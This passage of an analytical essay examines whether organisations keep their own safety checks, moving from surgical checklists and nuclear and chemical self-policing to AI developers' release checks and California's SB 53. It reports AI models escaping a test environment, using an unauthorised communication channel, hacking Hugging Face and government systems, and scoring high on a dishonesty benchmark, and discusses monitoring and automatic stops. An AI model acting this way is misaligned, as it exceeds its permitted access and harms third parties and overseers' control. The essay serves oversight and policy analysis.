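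Critics have argued that the study was too small to detect a benefit. Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop the checklist, points out in *When checklists work and when they don't* that many of the operations, such as eye surgery, carry almost no risk of death, so they reveal little about whether the checklist saves lives. Urbach and colleagues reply that their study was large enough to find the effects that earlier studies had reported. Both have a point. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out the near-halving in the eight-hospital study but not the 18% reduction that Gawande cites from US veterans' hospitals. Even the fall from 0.71% to 0.65%, if it was real and due to the checklist, would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

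Ontario had also not required team training. Timing is another possible explanation, because deaths in the veterans' hospitals began to fall only after about three months and continued to fall for a year. However, Urbach and colleagues found similar results over longer periods, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late.

### Whether Ontario's surgeons used the checklist

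The explanation most relevant to release checks is that staff recorded checks they had not properly done. In The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape says the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". He cites a British study in which observers found that teams complied with 55% of the checks before surgery and 9% afterwards. In a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff fully completed it for 39% of operations.

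In Ontario, a coordinator at each hospital, often a nurse in the operating room, decided whether the team had completed the checklist. Four critics wrote in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* that nobody audited the figures. One of them, a former surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, recalled surgeons there who needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously.

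If the critics are right, Ontario's ministry was like a drug regulator that reads finished files and never visits the laboratory. A hospital that honestly reported 60% would have looked bad next to its neighbours, while one that falsely reported 99% ran almost no risk. The ministry could embarrass a hospital for a low figure but could not detect a skipped check, so it was not an outside enforcer in the sense used here. Ontario is therefore a failure of compulsory reporting, and is little evidence of what inspectors in the operating room would have achieved.

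The checklist may also be less effective than its supporters believe. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) note in their reply to critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, that North American hospitals had required many of the checklist's items for years. A checklist can't add much if staff already do what is on it. They also warn against inferring a benefit from better survival among patients whose teams completed the list, because staff are more likely to omit it in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

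Other research does not settle the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments in a random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. That suggests the checklist can work when a hospital introduces it carefully. Someone would have had to observe or record a random sample of operations in Ontario to learn whether teams really used the checklist 98% of the time, which would mean the checklist was weak, or only half the time, which would mean the reporting was unreliable.

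### Chemical companies that policed themselves

Industries sometimes write joint rules to avoid stricter regulation or repair a damaged reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. For its first decade, the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

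*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal government. Members tended to pollute more than comparable companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly after the programme started. One explanation is that membership improved some companies' image without requiring much of them. Companies estimate their own emissions, though, so members may have looked worse partly because they reported more honestly.

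In two later studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but reduced its accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and stop its sales, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. In the cost model, *H*, the company's own loss from a fault, is therefore much larger for accidents. These results are consistent with the idea that companies keep the promises that serve their own interests, although the safety codes may simply have been better written than the pollution codes.

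### Nuclear plants and their peers

An accident at one company can harm its competitors. In the earlier example, a company saved $1.5 million on average by skipping a check that had a 1% chance of catching a fault. If the same fault would also cost each of 30 other companies $10 million, through new regulations and lost public trust, skipping the check costs those companies a combined $3 million on average. They would gain by forcing the first company to run the check, if they could find out when it skipped the check and punish it for doing so.

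Chemical companies had a shared reputation but no such means of protecting it. American nuclear operators developed theirs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and give the plant a confidential rating. Chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare with others.

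In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits INPO with greatly improving how the industry ran its plants. But INPO has always worked alongside other pressures on operators. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute, potentially more than $100 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down.

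INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric for years to fix serious problems at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, without much success. The NRC shut the plant down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then told the company's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives left. Peer pressure was evidently far more effective once the regulator had closed the plant and the company needed approval to reopen it.

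Peers and regulators can also miss the same fault. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage built up over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC examined the plant. The NRC had wanted an inspection for possible cracks by the end of 2001 but agreed to let the owner wait until February.

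INPO's share of the improvement is unknown because every American operator is a member, which leaves researchers no comparable group of non-members, and because the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Whatever that share is, INPO is poor evidence that an industry can do without outside enforcement. No single operator controls it, and with the backing of an insurer and a regulator, it is close to being an outside enforcer itself.

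### Which companies keep their promises

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and fix them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used data on industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that had promised to police themselves went on to comply better.

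Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor compliance record. Regulators choose which plants to watch, and companies choose whether to make the promise, so the study can't prove that surveillance caused the difference. But the pattern suggests that voluntary commitments work best when added to enforcement and are least effective at the companies with the most to improve.

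The finding about threats matters for anyone designing a mandate, because a company that signs up only to escape a penalty has little reason to do more than sign. Routine surveillance of all companies may avoid this problem, because it does not pressure any one company into a promise but still makes broken promises easier to notice.

### When internal checks last

These cases suggest four conditions that help people keep up a check on their own. None of the studies tested the conditions separately, so it is unclear how many a company needs.

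**Quick feedback.** Before the Michigan programme, the median unit had two bloodstream infections every three months. If a unit's true rate had stayed at that level, its chance of going six months without an infection would have been less than 2%. Staff could therefore see fairly soon that their precautions were working. A pilot who checks the controls before every flight may never see such evidence. When faults are too rare to show whether precautions work, managers can measure whether people take them, as Haynes and colleagues did, but then someone has to make sure that the measurements are recorded honestly.

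**Harm that falls on the firm.** In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape contrasts surgeons with pilots, who go down with the plane. Patients bear almost all the harm from a hospital's mistakes, so hospitals have a weaker financial reason to prevent them. The difference between accidents and emissions in the chemical industry fits this pattern. But the pilots at Bedford skipped the control check even though their own lives were at stake, so personal risk does not make people do checks once they have stopped believing the harm will happen.

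A nurse who can stop work when a doctor skips a step can prevent the harm immediately, while an inspector may arrive months later. This works only if managers back the nurse. In Michigan, a senior hospital executive had to commit to the project in writing and join the unit's team, which made it harder for a doctor to overrule a nurse who objected. At Boeing, by contrast, someone from outside an employee's unit could press that employee to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards.

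When one company's failure would hurt its competitors, they have a motive to check its work. They understand that work and may spot problems that a government inspector would miss. They also have reasons to go easy on each other, since they may be inspected later themselves and a public scandal would hurt them all. The chemical industry had this shared motive after Bhopal but achieved little on pollution. The nuclear industry also had regular inspections, consequences for a bad rating, and a regulator that could close the plant.

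## What is known of release checks at AI developers

Nobody has counted how often AI developers skip release checks, though researchers have counted catheter infections in intensive care units and missed control checks on business flights. The public knows of only a handful of cases at AI developers, which came out through the companies' own documents, leaks to journalists, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group that compares developers' promises with their releases.

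| Case | Form of skipping | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives testers less time (2024 and 2025) | Cut short | Reported by journalists |
| xAI releases a model that exceeds its own limit for dishonesty (2025) | Omitted or waived | Alleged, on the basis of a published score |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards (February 2026) | Waived or redefined | Alleged; OpenAI disputes it |
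| Google relies on an older model's tests for an updated product (February 2026) | Omitted | Alleged; Google says it ran further tests |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause (February 2026) | Redefined | Admitted |
| OpenAI keeps testing models after warnings (May to July 2026) | Precautions omitted | Partly admitted, partly reported by journalists |

None of these companies is accused of inventing test results, but this is weak evidence that it never happens, because outsiders rarely see the AI developers' records that could reveal it. At Ranbaxy, FDA investigators exposed false signatures by checking who had been at the plant on the day of the signatures.

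### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess new models, where it had previously given them months. The company replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

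Automation would have to make up for a lot of lost testing time. Suppose six months of testing has a 90% chance of revealing a dangerous capability, and testers who haven't found it yet are equally likely to find it in any given week. One week of the same testing would then have about an 8% chance of revealing it. Some capabilities do seem to take time to find, since one tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. But neither newspaper showed that the shorter tests had missed a danger in a later model.

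### Disputes over what a rule requires

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards in case a model with this rating acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its true capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

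OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its position has a weakness. The company says it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks unaided. A drug maker could not release a batch without a reliable test for each required property, but OpenAI's framework lets the company decide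 for itself whether to release a model without one.

OpenAI also explained its interpretation only when it released the model. If it had amended the framework a month earlier, it could have released the same model under the new wording, and critics would have had time to object. Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the Midas Project's work, adds that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

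Google's case concerns when a new version needs new tests. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

In reply to the Midas Project, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

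Google may have run the further evaluations before the launch and not published them, or it may have run them afterwards, in which case it relied on an older system's results to release a much stronger one. Dated results would show which happened, but only Google has them.

xAI set itself a limit that left less room for interpretation. Under its framework of August 2025, it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks for a user. The exception would be more convincing if xAI had written it into the framework the week before.

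A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. A single score that close to the limit is weak evidence that the model meets it. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions, a model that lies 51% of the time in the long run will score 49% or lower about one time in ten. If a developer ran the test five times and reported only the best result, such a model would pass about 40% of the time, much as a weak batch of a drug can pass if a laboratory keeps retesting it. Nobody has accused xAI of doing this. A framework could prevent it by fixing the number of runs in advance, as Judge Wolin required of Barr Laboratories.

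The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and has an interest in finding violations. But its allegations against OpenAI, Google and xAI rest largely on what the companies themselves published, so anyone can check most of the evidence.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause development if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards that were not ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic made the change openly, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

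Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher), because finding a dangerous capability could have forced Anthropic into a commercially devastating slowdown while its rivals kept building. He does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

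The cost model for release decisions predicts this kind of pressure. A compulsory pause greatly increases *R*, the cost of dealing with a known fault. If *R* exceeds *H*, the company's loss from releasing the faulty product, a strict rule for responding to a bad result can weaken the test.

By lowering *R*, Anthropic may have made it easier for staff to report what they find, but it has also made those findings less likely to stop a release. A company could keep the strict rule and still have an honest test if someone with nothing to lose from a pause ran the test. Auditors in Gujarat similarly became more truthful once the plants no longer chose or paid them.

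Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing providers who fund expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Anthropic's change fits their prediction. But it would amount to skipping a check only if the company then released a model that the old policy would have stopped, and Gallagher does not identify one.

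### Warnings inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of their test environment and broke into some of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so the tests were release checks. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. Staff therefore depended heavily on monitoring to notice problems.

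Two employees had warned top executives months earlier that the monitoring was inadequate. The New York Times saw their emails, and its report appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

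OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster.

The later events come mainly from OpenAI's own investigation, as told in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and by Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*:

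| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models communicating through a channel they were not meant to have, and reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders who later handled the July problems |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the models | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
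| 5 July | An internal service had failed the day before because of the models' activity | The security team opened an incident and fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the tests then resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |
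| 20–21 July | Investigators connected the models to the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not know about it until a week later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training and testing.

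### How the warnings were missed

OpenAI says that one team saw the behaviour in May, but that the leaders in charge of the July response did not know that the channel existed or why it mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats the May sighting as something the whole company knew. Knowledge was similarly uneven at Boeing in Renton, where some workers knew that a colleague had opened the door plug but the inspector who signed off the work did not.

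Warning signs look less serious when each is seen by a different person. Suppose staff think there is a 1% chance that a model is badly out of control, and that each of three independent warning signs is five times as likely to appear if it is as if it isn't. Someone who sees one sign should raise the estimate to about 5% and might reasonably carry on with the test, while someone who sees all three should raise it to about 56%.

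Scattered information is a weaker excuse for the decision on 27 June to let the test run, because the responders had already traced the alert to the models. If OpenAI's rules required staff to stop a test when a model exceeded its permitted limits, they waived that rule by letting it run. If the rules left the decision to staff, they had to weigh a definite delay against an uncertain harm, and the misbehaviour had done no obvious damage yet. This resembles the early stages of normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to a departure from the rules by seeing it repeatedly, but it is unclear whether the on-call staff had seen anything like it before.

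The release date may have mattered less on 27 June than it did in the earlier emails. No published account shows that the on-call staff were thinking about a launch. The executives' reported answer concerned monitoring in general, so it could help explain why OpenAI was poorly prepared, but not why staff let this test continue. The evidence for that answer is also weaker than the evidence for the later missed signals, which OpenAI has admitted. The public knows about the emails only through a newspaper and the employees who spoke to it.

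CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security. The behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the attack. Better monitoring could have given staff more chances to notice it and stop the tests, but would not have removed its cause.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident independently. They spoke to OpenAI's staff and received about 1,300 records of the models' actions and reasoning. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period was useful for studying the models' behaviour. But by then the staff had sent their warnings, the on-call team had let the test run, and the security team had opened its incident of 5 July, so outsiders have no independent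 account of those decisions.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Sabin. The similarity suggests that developers in general had underestimated what their models could do in a test, though each company may have made its own mistakes.

### Releases that developers held back

Developers have also delayed or withdrawn models to their own disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused its staff's use of a new model after the model worked around the company's controls. Before restoring access, the company rebuilt its safeguards and tested them by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI said the new controls caught far more of the unwanted actions. The model was used only within OpenAI, so outsiders had little chance of noticing the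 problem. This makes the case one of the better signs that an internal check can work without outside enforcement, although the account is OpenAI's own and concerns only "a small set" of situations.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its work on new models and delayed the release of its next major model, Astra. It also spent more on monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed during development at 20%. Accepting that much extra computing goes beyond publishing a promise, but OpenAI had also just seen, in a serious incident, how large *H* could be.

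On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk that it would act without authorisation.

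The release check appears to have worked here. Staff found a problem in a finished model, and the company delayed a product that customers would probably have paid for. In the case of the reported emails, by contrast, the release date had apparently taken priority over the staff's concerns. OpenAI may have learned from the July incident, or it may have judged that a second one would be far more damaging.

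OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Eleven days can be long enough to repair a specific weakness, but the length of the pause does not show whether the company met its own condition for resuming.

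On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had dropped its written commitment to pause nine months earlier, so its managers were evidently still willing to stop releases without one.

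The old commitment, though, was a rule adopted in advance, so staff, customers and rivals could know what would happen if a test went badly. The pause is at managers' discretion, and they can end it whenever they choose. A company that halts general releases may still train more capable models and let its own staff use them. The pause was less than a week old by early December, so there has been no time to see how it holds up against commercial pressure.

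### How much outside pressure there was

The companies made these decisions while outsiders were paying attention, which makes it harder to credit internal checks for them. Executives at other AI companies demanded details after OpenAI announced its involvement in the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Representative Greg Casar called the incident "extremely alarming", The National (2026) reports. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

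OpenAI was under even greater pressure when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump the next day, and NPR describes new demands that technology companies answer for misuse of their models. Releasing a doubtful model that week could have seriously hurt the company even if the model had caused no harm.

At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition for caution called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed. Employees can influence a developer because it needs their skills, but managers can dismiss them, and they cannot fine the company or block a release.

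None of the available accounts shows that an outside body ordered OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic to pause its releases. The decisions were voluntary, but both companies could expect investigations, bad publicity or new laws if they released a dangerous model. In the cost model, such expectations increase *H*, the company's own loss from a faulty release. They may also increase *aF*, the expected penalty for skipping a check, if managers think an investigator will discover that they skipped it.

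The holds are therefore good evidence that developers do not always put a release first, but weak evidence of what they do when outside attention fades. A better comparison would cover all the models a company considered releasing over several years. If its safety staff raised similar concerns in quiet periods and the company held back just as many models, its internal checks would be the main reason for the holds. If holds clustered around scandals and investigations, outside pressure would be the more likely cause.

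### OpenAI's new review steps

The process that OpenAI published in November 2026 requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The first review gives the company a chance to stop a dangerous model before staff rely on it, when a delay would still cause relatively little disruption.

During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during staff use, it tests whether a model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For external release, it adds protections against misuse and large-scale misbehaviour.

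OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the system must then halt the model's output within 35 seconds.

The automatic stop addresses the weakness that the June alert exposed, because it does not depend on someone deciding that the problem is serious. The 35-second system would have made little difference that day, because it helps only after someone decides to act, and the on-call staff never wanted to stop the test.

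An automatic stop can also fail. The interlock on the Gulfstream G-IV passed a review of its drawings, but nobody tested the finished mechanism until after a fatal crash. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment, which should reveal some weaknesses before another model exploits them. These tests may still miss faults that neither the staff nor the testing models look for.

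The reviews between stages depend more on judgement. In September, OpenAI said it wanted its safety documentation to develop into full "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. It called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. A review can therefore require a written argument without an agreed standard for how convincing it must be.

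OpenAI's leadership can still overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The new reviews would be easier to evaluate if OpenAI recorded how often they delayed a model, how often managers overruled the reviewers, and why. Steady approvals could mean that staff fix problems before the review or that reviewers are reluctant to refuse approval.

The four outside assessors working inside OpenAI are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's protocols for them cover access to a secure workplace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These arrangements could let them examine decisions like those of May and June, which the earlier investigation by METR and Redwood did not cover. How much they learn will depend on which records they can see and whether employees feel free to talk to them.

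Tomek Korbak and colleagues say their dismissals left other employees afraid to raise concerns and unsure how they may work with outside organisations. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He and his colleagues deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. This is one side of an employment dispute, but fear among staff could weaken the new process whether or not the dismissals were justified, because reviewers and outside assessors both need people to tell them about problems.

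### What outsiders cannot see

The public may never learn of the most successful checks. If a test reveals a fault early in development, engineers can retrain the model and release it months later without anyone outside the company knowing there was a problem. A model the company abandons may never get a public name. Outsiders are much more likely to hear about a missed warning that ends in an attack on another company.

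Developers that disclose little also look better in this record. The Midas Project could compare xAI's coding model with xAI's limit because xAI had committed to a number and the model's score was public. A company that promised only to consider honesty "carefully" could have released the same model without giving critics a clear rule to cite. OpenAI's admissions about May and June make its decisions easier to criticise than those of a developer that has published no investigation of its incidents.

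Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the models before the July attack, although these might help outsiders judge how predictable the misbehaviour was. OpenAI may have good reason to withhold some technical details, since a full description of an attack can help someone repeat it. But it can withhold those details and still describe who knew about a warning and why they let a test continue.

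A developer could make its record easier to judge by keeping a register of every decision to move a model to a new stage, including the checks required, any failures or waivers, and the outcome. Assessors could then choose entries at random and compare them with test logs and staff messages from the time. They could count the releases that a check had quietly delayed or changed, as well as those that went ahead without a check.

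## Who can enforce release checks on AI developers

California does not make AI developers keep a register of their release decisions. Since January 2026, however, it has made the largest ones publish safety rules and follow them, so a developer that skips its own checks may now be breaking the law. Other governments and some private organisations also examine developers' checks, with very different powers:

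| Who | What they can see | What they can demand | What they can impose | What they have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | Published reports, confidential summaries, tips from employees | Safety rules, and reports on new models and serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No penalty in the cases below |
| California's attorney general, under general law | What a company hands over, or what a court makes it produce | Documents and testimony | Through a court: orders, $2,500 per violation, surrender of profits | Sued OpenAI in November 2026 |
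| European Commission | Documents and the models themselves | Information, access for testing, safety measures | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, withdrawal of a model | Sent its first information requests |
| New York, from 2027 | Published safety rules and incident reports | Reports within 72 hours of an incident | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Nothing yet |
| Private reviewers such as METR | What the developer agrees to show them | Nothing | Bad publicity | Reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 |

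### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is the bill number of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy. The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which must:

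- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments, with the results, when they release a new or substantially changed model
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

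A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The state mostly sees what developers write about themselves, because SB 53 gives it no inspectors and no right to repeat a test. The law does protect employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general. A developer that redacts a published document must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later find out what the developer removed. The public will learn less, because the yearly incident summaries that the Office of Emergency Services will publish from 2027 will be anonymous,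 according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

Each developer chooses what its framework promises and can change it. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day, and publish the change and its justification a few weeks later. Outsiders would learn of the change too late to object before the release.

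Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. One would have required developers to hire auditors from 2030 to check whether they followed their own safety rules, according to a California State Assembly analysis. According to another Assembly analysis, lawmakers later cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made assessments of internal use confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

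### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document to comply with SB 53 and kept their existing frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which also serves as the public summary of its safety rules under European law. It says the older Preparedness Framework will still set out the company's own approach, including where that goes beyond legal requirements.

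Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance document has some advantages. California and Europe define dangerous risks differently, and a company may be more willing to set ambitious goals if it won't be fined for missing them. But SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it adopted under the law, so promises that appear only in a voluntary policy are harder to enforce. Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy without amending its compliance document. SB 53 still applies to voluntary policies in some cases, because it also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

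A violation is easier to prove when the compliance document makes a promise that anyone can check, such as publishing a specific score. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it uses a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. A prosecutor would find it hard to show that such a judgment broke the rules.

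### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's compliance document lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes tiers from 1 (the least dangerous) to 3 for each risk except manipulation, because OpenAI's approach to that risk is still exploratory.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had earlier accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, alleges that the company then ignored these tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI gave no tiers in the system cards for its next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements.

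OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework before releasing them, and published the evaluations. For cyberattacks, Astra's Critical rating gives readers much the same information as a tier would. Loss of control is a bigger gap because, according to the Midas Project, the framework has no category for it. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after its models had escaped a test environment.

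Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on whether it assigned the tiers and kept them private, or never assigned them. In its compliance document, OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it has some room to argue that it didn't have to assign them. It also promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches. If OpenAI did assign tiers, it would have to explain why it left them out, since SB 53 requires a summary of the results. The missing manipulation tier probably doesn't matter in California, because the law doesn't define manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

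### What a $1 million penalty can deter

In the cost model, a company does a check if *c* < *pH* + *aF*, where *a* is the chance that an enforcer catches it skipping the check and *F* is the penalty. Under SB 53, a penalty also requires a court case, which only the attorney general can bring. The chance of a penalty is therefore lower than the chance that somebody notices a violation.

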